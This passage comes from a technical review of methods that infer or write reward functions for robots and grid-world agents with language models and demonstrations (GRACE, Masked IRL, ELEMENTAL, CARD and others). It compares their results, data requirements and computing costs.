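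The gap between eight and 2,000 demonstrations may therefore be due as much to the difference in inputs as to the difference in methods. A fairer test would have given GAIL a small network that takes the grid as input. In the robot tests, both methods presumably worked from the same lists of numbers, and GAIL's disadvantage mostly disappears, which supports this explanation.

GAIL was also at a disadvantage in BabyAI because only the final state of each demonstration counted as expert behaviour, for both GAIL and GRACE. GRACE still learns exactly which states are successes, and its language model can add partial credit for approaching them. GAIL normally learns from every state an expert passes through, so the learner gets a higher reward for following the expert's route. With only final states, its discriminator becomes a test for success, and its reward may be nearly as sparse as the true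 one.

The claim that GRACE needed less data is well supported for BabyAI but cannot be checked for MuJoCo. On MuJoCo, GAIL and AIRL had 200 trajectories each, but Sapora and colleagues do not report how many demonstrations GRACE used.

None of the result tables includes behavioural cloning. This is a significant gap because cloning does not require a reward. Cloning the 2,000 expert trajectories available for each maze level would have shown whether inferring a reward had any advantage over imitating the experts directly.

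### Behavioural cloning and newer imitation methods

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tested 15 imitation methods on four MuJoCo robots, using one expert trajectory per robot. They scored the methods on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. The table shows the scores for six of the methods and for the demonstration itself.

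| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 12.7 | 4.6 |
| GAIL | 7.8 | −0.3 | 2.1 | −2.0 | 1.9 |
| AIRL | 1.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| WDAIL | 107.7 | 38.3 | 126.1 | 87.6 | 89.9 |
| DIFO | 98.5 | 78.6 | 99.4 | 93.5 | 92.5 |
| LWAIL | 108.8 | 90.4 | 106.5 | 90.5 | 99.1 |
| The demonstration | 113.2 | 88.4 | 106.8 | 117.0 | 106.4 |

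Behavioural cloning, GAIL and AIRL learned almost nothing from one trajectory, even though they had the expert's actions as well as its states. The new method, LWAIL, had only the states but performed nearly as well as the demonstration on three of the four robots.

LWAIL is an adversarial method like GAIL, but its discriminator measures the distance between states differently. Ordinary distance can be misleading because two points on opposite sides of a wall have similar coordinates, even though getting from one to the other may take a long detour. Before imitation starts, LWAIL therefore trains a network on 10,000 pairs of successive states from random movement. The network learns which states an agent can reach from which others, and maps them into a space where states are close together if it is easy to get from one to the other. The discriminator then compares the learner with the expert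 in this learned space, and its output becomes the reward. When Yang and colleagues removed the learned space, the average score fell from 99.1 to 74.4, with most of the loss on Walker and Ant.

LWAIL's scores are not directly comparable with GRACE's, so they can't be used to tell which method is better. The two studies used different simulators and demonstrations. Yang and colleagues also trained their policies with TD3, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, instead of PPO, and tested HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, instead of Humanoid. GRACE's percentages are relative to PPO's return, while a score of 100 for LWAIL represents a particular expert's performance.

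GAIL and AIRL are weak baselines when demonstrations are scarce, so outperforming GAIL with eight demonstrations would not be remarkable for an imitation method in 2026. GRACE's clearest advantage over methods like LWAIL is that its reward is a program people can read, whereas LWAIL's is a neural network.

Neural IRL has also moved on since AIRL. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, avoid the usual alternation between updating the reward and retraining the policy. They train a diffusion policy, which learns to turn random noise into expert actions through many small corrections. If the expert is close to optimal, each correction also shows which way to change an action to increase its long-term value. From these directions, the method reconstructs Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state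 s, and V(s), the value of being in state s. It then obtains the reward by subtraction:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

For example, if an action is worth 10 in total, the next state is worth 9, and γ is 0.99, the action's immediate reward is 10 − 0.99 × 9 = 1.09. The corrections only compare actions within the same state, so the method needs an extra stage to estimate the relative values of different states.

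Chen and colleagues report that this takes a third to a half of the training time of the fastest competing methods in most settings, with rewards that are at least as good. They tested it on mazes, a simulated kitchen, a robot hand that holds a pen, and a block-pushing task. GRACE's tests included none of these tasks, so we don't know how it would compare with a current neural IRL method.

### A comparison without new practice

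*PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compares language-model rewards with behavioural cloning more directly. It uses offline learning, in which the agent cannot practise and has to learn from a fixed set of recordings, here of mixed quality. GPT-4o writes reward code from a task description and one expert trajectory. The code labels every step in the recordings with a reward, and an offline algorithm called IQL trains a policy on the labelled data. PROF compares the generated reward with both cloning and the true reward on the same recordings, though it is not strictly IRL because GPT-4o also receives the task description.

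Sun and colleagues tested three robots with three sets of recordings each. On the same 0-to-100 scale, averages calculated from their totals are 51.9 for behavioural cloning, 76.9 for IQL with the true reward and 80.5 for IQL with PROF's rewards. Cloning's scores vary widely between sets of recordings for the same robot, so its average is probably low because it copied all the recordings, including the mediocre ones. A reward helps here because it lets the algorithm favour the better parts of the data.

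More than half of PROF's advantage over the true reward comes from one set of hopper recordings, on which the true-reward policy scored 91.5 with a standard deviation of 14.3. On most of the other sets, the two scored within about four points of each other. SEABO, which uses no language model, gives each recorded step a higher reward the closer it is to the nearest step in the expert's trajectory. It averaged 79.3, so GPT-4o's code scored only about one point higher than a simple similarity measure on these running and hopping robots.

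On harder tasks the gap was sometimes larger. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to reach a target in a maze and the true reward is sparse, Sun and colleagues found that PROF improved on the true reward by 8.6% on average and SEABO by 7.8%. On tasks with a robot hand, the improvements were 102.3% for PROF and 52.2% for SEABO.

The true reward influenced these results in two ways. Sun and colleagues used it to choose the expert trajectory, taking the one with the highest return in each dataset. They also compared several numbers of revisions to the reward code and used those that scored best, which were one for the running robots and two for the harder tasks. A user without the true reward would have to make both choices another way. However, PROF still beat SEABO on the running robots with two revisions instead of one.

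### Does the model infer the reward or remember it?

MuJoCo and BabyAI were public for years before OpenAI released GPT-4o, and their source code is online, so a language model might recognise a benchmark from a few recordings and reproduce its reward from training data. That would be useful in practice, but it would not be inference and would not help with a new task.

Ma and colleagues' argument for Eureka, based on GPT-4's training-data cutoff, can't apply to GRACE's results on BabyAI, which dates from 2018, or on the even older MuJoCo tasks. It could apply to AndroidWorld, which dates from 2024, but the agents there learned too little to provide useful evidence.

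Sapora and colleagues therefore built three new BabyAI levels. In PlaceBetween, the agent has to put an object on an empty cell between two other objects, in a straight line with them. In OpenMatchingDoor, it has to find a key and open the door of the same colour. In SortColors, a red ball and a blue ball are in the wrong rooms, and the agent has to swap them.

Only OpenMatchingDoor allows a useful comparison, because on the other two levels agents nearly always failed even with the true reward, and GRACE had matching scores of 0.09 and 0.00. On OpenMatchingDoor, the success rate was 0.79 with the true reward and 0.35 with GRACE. By contrast, on the 17 public levels GRACE averaged 0.81 and the true reward 0.74.

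This pattern is what we would expect if GRACE relied partly on memory, but one level is not enough to establish that. Unlike in most of the public levels, the instruction in OpenMatchingDoor doesn't name the door's colour. The program has to find the key in the grid and compare its colour with each door's, so the level may simply be harder to describe in code. The inferred rewards had perfect accuracy on held-out trajectories for the new levels too, so the model could evidently write a program that recognised success in a level it had never seen, although the program worked less well for training.

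The printed programs provide better evidence against simple recall. GRACE's first BabyAI program had the wrong numeric code for yellow, which GRACE corrected using the recordings. A model copying the public source code would probably have had the right number from the start. Another printed program assigns 3 to doors and 8 to boxes, but MiniGrid's public source code assigns them 4 and 7. The model seems to have learned that MiniGrid has a table of these codes without memorizing all of them.

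The hopper reward is even less like a memorised formula. GRACE received only numbered features, and the program that Sapora and colleagues print has no fixed bonus for staying upright, no height limit of 0.7 and no penalty for effort. It mainly adds three times feature 5 when that feature is positive and subtracts at least twice the absolute values of features 0 and 1.

In the standard order, feature 5 is forward speed, feature 0 is the height of the torso and feature 1 is its tilt. A torso's height cannot normally be negative, so the numbers were probably rescaled to make zero a typical value. If so, the program rewards moving forward and penalises an unusual height or tilt, which is similar in aim to the true reward but different in every term. The model's comments mention a "strong bonus" when features 0 and 1 are negative, but the code applies a penalty. The model seems unlikely to have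 produced this program by reciting the benchmark's source code.

Withholding the feature names makes it harder for the LLM to recall a known reward, but 11 numbers in a familiar order could still be enough to identify the hopper. A stricter test, which Sapora and colleagues did not run, would shuffle the features or use recordings of an expert with an unusual goal, such as hopping backwards at a fixed speed. A remembered reward would then produce the wrong behaviour, while one inferred from the recordings should still fit them.

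## What is gained by combining demonstrations with a description?

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a table, and the shortest path goes over a laptop. A person guides the arm along a path that passes 30 centimetres to one side of the laptop and stays close to the table. This demonstration fits at least two rewards, one for staying away from the laptop and one for staying low. If the laptop is somewhere else the next day, an arm following the second reward may carry the cup right past it.

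The sentence "stay away from the laptop" rules out the second reward but doesn't give a distance. Language models are poor at filling in such numbers. Zeng and colleagues describe a model that set a four-legged robot's torso height to 0.3 metres for a moonwalk and, when asked why, called the value "arbitrary". The recording does contain a distance, so several methods use language to decide what the reward may depend on and demonstrations to fit the rest.

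### Masked IRL

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the cup-carrying task. Its reward r(s|ℓ) is a neural network that takes a state s and an instruction ℓ, so one network can serve many users with different preferences. The state has 19 numbers, with 12 for the position and orientation of the robot's gripper and seven for the positions of a person, a laptop and the table.

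The network learns by maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method which assumes that people usually, but not always, choose paths with a high reward:

$$p(\tau \mid \ell) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{s\in\tau} r(s \mid \ell)\Big).$$

A path whose total reward is 2 points higher than another's is therefore e² (about seven) times as likely. The training loss L_IRL is the sum of −log p over the demonstrations, so it falls as the recorded paths become more probable. But with only a few recordings, the network can fit them using accidental patterns, such as where the person happened to be standing.

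To prevent this, GPT-4o receives the instruction with a description of the state and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For "stay away from the laptop", it should mark the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant and everything else as irrelevant. Training then adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any change in the reward:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s\in\tau}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}\mid\ell)-r(s\mid\ell)\,\big|\Big], \qquad J = L_{\text{IRL}} + \lambda L_{\text{mask}}.$$

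Here m_j is the mark for number j, and s^(j) is the state with noise added to that number. If moving the person lowers the reward from 1.0 to 0.7, L_mask grows by 0.3. Moving the laptop adds nothing to L_mask because its marks are 1. The weight λ was 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot. The trained network takes only a state and an instruction as input, without a mask.

Users often give vaguer instructions, such as "stay away". To complete them, GPT-5 first compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path stays further from the table, the model can complete the instruction as "stay away from the table". When several completions fit, it returns all of them, and each becomes an additional training example.

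### What the headline numbers mean

Hwang and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who cared about up to five things: the cup's orientation and its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each of the five had a weight of 1, −1 or 0, which gives 242 possible preferences if at least one weight is nonzero. The main measure is the win rate, or how often the learned reward scores the better of two new trajectories higher. Guessing would give 50%.

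Masked IRL was compared with two alternatives. One uses the same network and instructions but no masks. The other, explicit masking, sets every irrelevant number in the state to zero before the network receives the state.

The summary of the paper reports that Masked IRL performs up to 15% better while using up to 4.7 times less data. These appear to be separate results. The 15% is the largest gain in win rate, which MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* describes as the robot identifying users' preferences up to 15 percent more often. If this is a relative gain, like other percentages in the paper, a win rate of 70% would rise to about 80%. The network without masks needed 4.7 times more demonstrations to match Masked IRL, a figure Hwang and colleagues call an average in their results but a maximum in their summary. Explicit masking needed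 up to 33% more demonstrations than Masked IRL.

These tests show that language makes demonstrations more useful, but they don't show how much demonstrations add to a clear instruction, because Hwang and colleagues did not test a reward written from the instruction alone. Every weight was 1 or −1, so an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop" almost determines the true reward by itself.

Demonstrations clearly matter when instructions are vague. In a test with six simple preferences, GPT-5 received either a relation without an object ("stay close") or an object without a relation ("table"). Its completions included the correct one 76.4% of the time, while guessing among three objects or two relations would succeed about 42% of the time. The prompt made the task easier by including worked examples for both kinds of instruction and hints about measuring distance from each object.

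The masks from different kinds of instruction compare as follows. Precision is the share of numbers the model marked as relevant that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that the model marked.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Vague, then completed by GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Completing the instruction removed many irrelevant numbers from the mask but slightly lowered recall, probably because a wrong completion points the mask at the wrong object.

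When instructions were vague, Masked IRL with completed instructions had a 21.4% higher win rate than the network without masks. This figure somewhat overstates the method's advantage. Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5 five times and trained on the most accurate set of completions, which a user without the right answers could not identify. The models trained on completed instructions also received completed instructions during testing.

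For the real-robot test, two experts guided a Franka arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations, 24 for each of 50 preferences. (MIT AeroAstro's article mentions 50 demonstrations, which probably refers to the preferences.) The learned reward was then used to pick the best path from a set of candidates, for preferences it had not been trained on. Regret, the gap in true reward between the chosen path and the best available one, was 59.4% and 44.8% lower than with the two alternatives. When the instruction was to stay close to the table and away from the person's face, the network without masks often failed to do both, according to the *Masked IRL* project page.

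### Features from the model, weights from the data

A mask can only select from numbers already in the state. In a related approach, the language model writes a feature function φ(s) that calculates a few meaningful quantities, and IRL fits a weight for each. The reward is their weighted sum, R(s) = θ·φ(s).

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) build the feature list one item at a time in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*. Their method, ALGAE, shows GPT-4o the demonstration and the best path under the current reward. GPT-4o names one feature that explains the difference, such as distance from the laptop, and writes code to calculate it. IRL then refits the weights, and the cycle repeats until the robot's path resembles the demonstration.

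The cup-carrying tests separate the contributions of language and demonstrations. The scores below are for tests in which the cup's destination changed after training, and they range from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Hidden preference | IRL on the raw state | Features from the description, weights from IRL | Features and weights from the description | ALGAE |
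|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Stay near the table | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Keep the cup upright | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Avoid the person | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

IRL on the 97 numbers in the raw state averaged 0.38, the same as choosing paths at random, so it learned nothing useful from them. When the features came from the description alone, fitting their weights did no better than letting the language model set them. Results improved when the model also used the demonstration to choose the features. Peng and colleagues found that without the demonstration, the model listed many irrelevant features. However, ALGAE had an advantage because it used the true features to decide when the robot's path was close enough to stop.

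*ELEMENTAL*, by Letian Chen, Nina Moorman and Matthew Gombolay, applies the same division of labour to the harder IsaacGym robots, and shows its model pictures of a demonstration. IRL adjusts the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_{s}\phi(s)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}\Big[\sum_{s}\phi(s)\Big].$$

If the expert has more of a feature than the learner, its weight rises. PPO trains the policy between these updates.

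In one example, the task was to make a humanoid run as fast as possible. After the first round, the expert averaged 0.57 for speed and 0.94 for uprightness, while the learner averaged 0.40 and 0.99. IRL gave speed a weight of 0.69 and uprightness −0.11. The negative weight probably reflects the learner standing straighter than the expert, rather than a goal of leaning over. The model then rescaled the features and added one for sideways speed. In the second round, uprightness got a positive weight, and the learner's speed rose from about 4.0 to 5.0, compared with the expert's 5.7.

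### Comparison with imitation and with descriptions alone

In the ELEMENTAL experiments, each method that learns from demonstrations received five per task, while Eureka received only the description and its usual feedback from training. Each number is the average task score at the end of training, from the best of three runs.

| Task | Behavioural cloning | IRL without written features | Eureka | ELEMENTAL | True reward |
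|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 149.85 | 28.15 | 215.91 | 233.92 | 260.14 |
| Ball balance | 344.55 | 162.06 | 454.18 | 464.40 | 461.90 |
| Quadcopter | −1.19 | −1.87 | −0.22 | −0.30 | −0.27 |
| Franka cabinet | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Ant | −0.05 | 0.88 | 6.88 | 8.49 | 7.00 |
| Humanoid | −0.43 | 2.13 | 3.78 | 4.70 | 5.07 |
| Anymal | −2.14 | −2.22 | −4.24 | −0.83 | −0.03 |
| Allegro hand | 0.04 | 0.01 | 11.12 | 22.97 | 23.70 |
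| Shadow hand | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2.71 | 0.15 |

Cloning and ordinary IRL failed on most of the complex robots, so the written features made a large difference. The comparison with Eureka is less convincing. ELEMENTAL's reported 42.3% advantage counts the Shadow hand as a 100% improvement because Eureka produced no working code for it. Without that task, the average advantage is about 35%. Eureka also seems to have performed unusually badly in this comparison. On Anymal it did worse than a random policy (−2.45). In Gao and colleagues' tests, which also used GPT-4o, it beat the human-written reward on both Anymal and the Shadow hand.

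ELEMENTAL's rewards also resembled the true ones more closely than Eureka's did. Their correlation with the true reward was at least 0.85 on seven of the nine tasks, compared with three for Eureka. On the ball-balancing task, Eureka's reward had a correlation of −0.53 with the true reward, yet an agent trained on it scored almost as well as one trained on the true reward.

The ELEMENTAL paper includes tests for memorised rewards, much like those missing from GRACE's evaluation. One test reversed the order of the numbers describing the ant's state, and another changed the goal to running backwards. Averaged over three runs, ELEMENTAL scored 6.80 on the original task, 7.40 with the numbers reversed and 7.41 running backwards. Eureka scored 4.44, 4.11 and 3.51. The paper suggests that GPT-4o had memorised the usual reward, but Eureka's scores varied by two to three points between runs, so their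 decline could be chance. ELEMENTAL's results are stronger evidence that fitted weights can adapt to an unusual goal.

### A successor that works from camera images

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to real robots, where the state information a simulator provides is not available. Its system, FLORA, tracks points on the gripper and objects in the camera image. A language model writes a function, including its stages and conditions, that measures progress from these points. Bayesian optimisation then tunes the function's thresholds and weights, using the results of earlier trials to choose which values to try next.

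FLORA fits these numbers to three demonstrations and checks the program on two others. The program scores well if its stages match labels from GPT-4.1, if progress rises over time, and if the resulting rewards are rarely negative. Neither step requires training a policy. FLORA then rewards changes in progress, much as Zhang and colleagues' method does. A separate success signal still defines the goal.

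After 20 minutes of training with FLORA's reward, a physical Franka arm opened a box and inserted a peg in all 20 attempts at each task. With ReWiND, a neural reward model that had also trained on a large collection of robot recordings, the arm opened the box 8 times and inserted the peg 5 times. Unscrewing a light bulb was harder, and after an hour the arm succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts with FLORA and none with ReWiND. FLORA's box-opening reward also worked for two boxes not in the demonstrations, with 18 and 17 successes after 30 minutes of new training.

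Xu and colleagues also replaced the program with a neural network and trained it on the same tracked points. The network followed progress in successful recordings slightly better (a correlation of 0.99 with time, against 0.97). But the program was better at ranking successes, partial successes and random movements, and its rankings agreed more closely with the true ones (0.80, against 0.60 for the network). The five successful recordings contain no examples of failure, so the program's advantage probably comes from the language model's knowledge of what the task requires. The gap was much smaller with the objects in new positions (0.57 against 0.52).

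### Features or a whole program?

Asking the language model only for features makes its task easier. About 80% of ELEMENTAL's first feature functions ran without errors, compared with under half of Eureka's first rewards. ELEMENTAL also needs few model calls. For most tasks it generates three feature functions in each of three rounds, whereas GRACE rewrites whole programs over as many as 100 generations. Fitting the weights requires many simulated episodes, though, so ELEMENTAL took 168 minutes per task on average, compared with 68 for Eureka.

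The main weakness is that IRL can only weight the features it receives. If the list for the cup task includes height but not distance from the laptop, IRL may reward staying low because that is the closest available explanation. ELEMENTAL's first lists were often inadequate. Without later revisions, its score fell from 0.36 to zero on the cabinet and from 22.97 to 0.02 on the Allegro hand. A weighted sum also can't express a rule such as "pull only after grasping the handle" unless the model writes that condition into a feature. If the model instead writes the whole reward function as a program, it can include any such rule, but it must also get the numbers right.

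### When the language is wrong or the demonstrations are incomplete

Masked IRL's penalty tolerates wrong masks better than explicit masking, which deletes the numbers marked irrelevant. If GPT-4o wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, explicit masking removes it, and the network can't learn to use it from any number of demonstrations. With the penalty, the network can still use the position if doing so improves its fit to the demonstrations enough to outweigh the penalty. In the simulations, explicit masking worked well with perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. Masked IRL still beat the network without masks.

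ELEMENTAL tested conflicting inputs by showing the model pictures of random behaviour, such as a humanoid falling over, while IRL still used the expert's recordings. Scores fell on eight of the nine tasks. The Allegro hand score fell only from 22.97 to 20.75, but the cabinet score fell to zero. Good recordings can therefore make up for misleading pictures on some tasks, but not when the model needs the pictures to find the right features. Errors in FLORA's stage labels had a smaller effect. Replacing GPT-4.1's labels with human ones raised FLORA's ranking score from 0.57 to 0.68 when objects were in new positions.

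Hwang and colleagues did not test instructions that contradict the demonstrations, such as "stay close to the laptop" paired with a path that avoids it. Their prompt requires GPT-5 to keep the user's exact wording, so it can fill gaps in an instruction but isn't supposed to correct mistakes. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the language model's expectations match the behaviour the user wants. An unusual preference is therefore a difficult case, even if the demonstrations show it clearly.

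Demonstrations can also be narrower than the user's intention. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to avoid laptops when the user wanted it to keep liquids away from anything water could damage. The method uses GPT-4o to infer the broader intention from the demonstrations and then match new objects to familiar ones that play the same role. In simulations with more than 50 new objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or by similar names.

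Finally, a person may neglect something that matters. If the cup passes the laptop at a different distance in every recording, the person may not care about the distance or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent this by giving each feature an attention level β_i as well as a weight θ_i:

$$p(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big).$$

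When the demonstrations carry no information about a feature (β_i = 0), every value of its reward weight θ_i fits them equally well, so analyzing the same data further cannot help. The robot looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations, names the uncertain feature, and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. In simulations with irrelevant objects on the table, GPT-5.2 removed the features a typical person wouldn't care about before the robot asked.

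Merker and colleagues tested this request on a real robot arm with 12 people who already knew the task's four goals. When the robot named the neglected feature, the participants' new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without an explanation, and by 0.016 when participants were first shown the robot's current behaviour. The effects are small, and the robot always named the correct feature in this study, which it would not always do in practice.

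## How many queries, training runs and demonstrations does it take?

Producing a reward function can require model calls, policy training runs, environment steps and demonstrations, and methods that use fewer of one usually need more of another. Training runs and environment steps should be counted separately, because ten short runs can take no more steps than one full run.

### What each method spends

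Direct judging needs by far the most queries. In the GRACE tests, each BabyAI agent trained for 10 million steps in episodes of at most 100 steps, or at least 100,000 episodes. Judging every episode with a language model would therefore take at least 100,000 queries per agent, and judging every step would take 10 million. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls step-by-step querying computationally prohibitive.

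When a language model writes reward code, the number of calls to it doesn't grow with the length of training. Eureka runs five searches of 80 candidates each per environment, for a total of 400 candidates, or 11,600 across the 29 tasks that Ma and colleagues tested. Each candidate that runs without crashing requires training a separate policy. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, ran Eureka on 12 manipulation tasks and found that 17% of its programs crashed. At that rate, 400 candidates would require about 330 training runs.

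GRACE averaged about 2,000 language model calls per MuJoCo task, which matches its settings of 100 generations with 20 new functions each. Ten full searches, one for each round of new data, would have taken 20,000 calls, so the rounds must have shared the generations or stopped early. The rounds also split a fixed number of environment steps, with a tenth going to each policy. In BabyAI, GRACE trained no policy until the reward was finished. Separate searches for 20 levels could still take 40,000 calls, but the multi-task search produced one reward function for many levels in fewer than 100 generations, or under 2,000 calls.

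*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang et al., 2026) keeps both LLM calls and training runs low. In its method, diagnostic refinement, the LLM writes one reward function and PPO trains on it for a trial of 500 episodes. If the success rate is too low, a program describes the likely fault and the LLM revises the code, up to three times, so the method takes one to four calls. Three trials and a final run of 3,000 episodes come to 4,500 episodes, 50% more than training without refinement. The method discards the trial policies and trains the final one from scratch.

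The table compares these requirements for one task. It includes two less demanding search methods, CARD and MLREF, explained later in this section. MLREF's number of calls is an estimate.

| Method | Model calls | Policies trained during the search | Extra practice during the search | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging in BabyAI | At least 100,000 | None | None | None |
| Text2Reward without human feedback | 1 | None | None | None |
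| CARD | 3 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 full runs | None |
| Diagnostic refinement in mazes | 1 to 4 | 1 to 3 | Up to half a full run | None |
| Eureka, five searches | 400 | About 330 | About 330 runs | None |
| MLREF, three searches | About 300 | 81 | 81 short runs | None |
| GRACE on MuJoCo | About 2,000 | 10 | One fixed budget, split ten ways | Not reported |
| GRACE on one BabyAI level | Up to 2,000 | None | None | 8 |
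| GAIL on one BabyAI level | None | None | None | 2,000 |

Most of the searches that use no demonstrations need a measure of task performance instead. Eureka and MLREF query the task score for every policy, and CARD and diagnostic refinement need each episode labeled as a success or failure.

### The price of a demonstration

GAIL makes no language model calls, but it performs poorly with few demonstrations. When Sapora and colleagues gave it ten trajectories instead of 200, its average across the four MuJoCo robots fell from 89% to 63% of the return that PPO reached on the true reward. On Walker, it fell from 74% to 30%.

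In BabyAI, a program generates demonstrations at almost no cost, so needing eight instead of 2,000 saves very little. It would save a lot if a person had to provide them. At one minute each, eight demonstrations would take eight minutes and 2,000 would take over 33 hours, or about $1,000 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour.

GRACE also needs negative examples, but these are often easy to find. For the phone tasks, Sapora and colleagues used 8 to 12 expert recordings per task and about 800 negative ones from an existing dataset. GRACE's advantage may not hold when expert recordings are plentiful. Sapora and colleagues note that GAIL can use very large datasets, but that it is unclear how well GRACE's search could.

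### An estimate in money

The figures below are estimates based on assumed round prices, not any provider's price list. They use $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for a leading commercial model, $0.50 and $2 for an open-weight model, and $0.50 an hour for a graphics card. A token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of one. Anyone with current prices can rescale the results.

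Sun and colleagues counted 662,882 tokens over 96 calls in one Eureka search, or about 6,900 per call. Their version made 96 calls instead of 80 because it wrote an initial batch and then revised it five times. The estimate starts from this measurement and assumes 6,000 input and 1,000 output tokens per call.

The prompts and programs printed in GRACE allow a rough estimate of the tokens used per query. In a hopper search, the instructions take about 400 tokens and the current reward function about 600. Statistics on the 11 state features might take another 1,000, and 20 badly scored states about 2,000. The total is about 4,000 input tokens, plus about 1,000 output tokens for the revised code and a short explanation.

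Training times come from Sun and colleagues, whose runs each took 0.5 to 4.1 hours on a single RTX 3090 graphics card. The GRACE row assumes that its ten short runs together took as long as one of these.

| Search | Input and output tokens | Commercial model | Open-weight model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, 400 candidates | 2.4 million and 0.4 million | $22 | $2 | $83 to $681 |
| GRACE, 2,000 calls | 8 million and 2 million | $90 | $8 | $0.25 to $2 |

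Training therefore accounts for most of Eureka's cost, while language model calls account for most of GRACE's. A cheaper language model would cut GRACE's cost by about 90% but hardly change Eureka's. GRACE's returns with the open-weight Qwen model were about as good as with GPT-4o, so this saving may involve little loss of performance.

Both rows could be far off for other tasks. The humanoid's state has hundreds of numbers, and if that raised GRACE's input to 40,000 tokens per call, the commercial model would cost $450. A model that reasons at length before answering would also produce many more output tokens. IsaacGym, by contrast, makes training much faster, and Eureka took 68 minutes per task in the ELEMENTAL tests.

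Training in parallel can shorten the wait without costing more. On a single graphics card, 80 training runs of 4.1 hours each take almost 14 days. With 16 cards, Eureka can train a whole batch at once and finish in under a day, using the same number of card-hours.

### Testing a reward on old trajectories

CARD, the system that Sun and colleagues built, avoids some training runs by testing new reward code on stored trajectories. It trains a policy on the model's first reward function and records 100 trajectories, noting which ones succeeded. When the model revises the code, CARD calculates what the new function would have paid on those recordings. A good reward should pay more for successes than for failures:

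$$\min_{\tau\,\in\,\text{successes}}\;\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t \;>\; \max_{\tau\,\in\,\text{failures}}\;\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t .$$

In practice, CARD trains a policy on a reward function only if the function gets the order right at least about 80% of the time. Otherwise, it reports the failed comparison to the model, with details of two trajectories, and asks for another revision.

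The formula divides by the length |τ| because successful episodes often end early. For example, a robot that opens a drawer in 100 steps with an average reward of 0.9 collects a total of 90, while one that hovers beside the drawer for 500 steps with an average of 0.5 collects 250. Without the division, the failure would score higher.

However, the discount factor γ partly undoes this correction. It shrinks later rewards, so a long trajectory has a lower average than a short one even if the reward is the same at every step. At a γ of 0.99, the value Sun and colleagues list for the Meta-World tasks, a reward function that gives 1 at every step regardless of what the robot does would score 0.63 on the 100-step success and 0.20 on the 500-step failure. If the software follows the printed formula, this useless function would pass the test. The test also can't work until a recorded trajectory has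 succeeded, which could take a long time on a hard task.

CARD used 14,182 tokens per task on average, about 47 times fewer than Eureka, although Sun and colleagues measured only one search of each per task. Most of the difference comes from making three calls instead of 96. Fewer calls also account for most of the saving in training runs. CARD always trains on the first and last functions, so with two revisions the trajectory test can save at most one run.

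Despite making few language-model calls, CARD matched or beat the other language-model methods on all 12 tasks, and roughly matched or beat expert-written rewards on 10. A third revision helped on the harder tasks but clearly lowered performance on two others, so more calls do not always produce a better reward. Making so few calls may hurt CARD more on unusual behaviours, such as the canter and the crab-crawl in the ROOT tests.

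### Reusing parts of a reward

Eureka rewrites the whole reward function in every round and can lose a useful term when it does. MLREF, which Liu and colleagues introduced in August 2026, instead keeps a pool of named modules. Each module is a short function for one aspect of the task, such as the distance to a handle, and the reward is a weighted sum of up to five modules.

In each round, the language model proposes three new versions of the pool by adding, deleting, modifying or rewriting modules. PPO trains a policy on a reward from each version. MLREF discards any version that scores too far below the best result so far and merges the modules from the rest. If all three fail, it goes back to the previous pool and tells the language model what went wrong.

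The weights combine the model's own judgement with evidence from training. A module gets more credit if its reward rose and fell with the task score. This is only a correlation, so a module can also get credit when the agent improved for some other reason. MLREF therefore gives a small bonus to modules it has rarely used, so that it tries them too.

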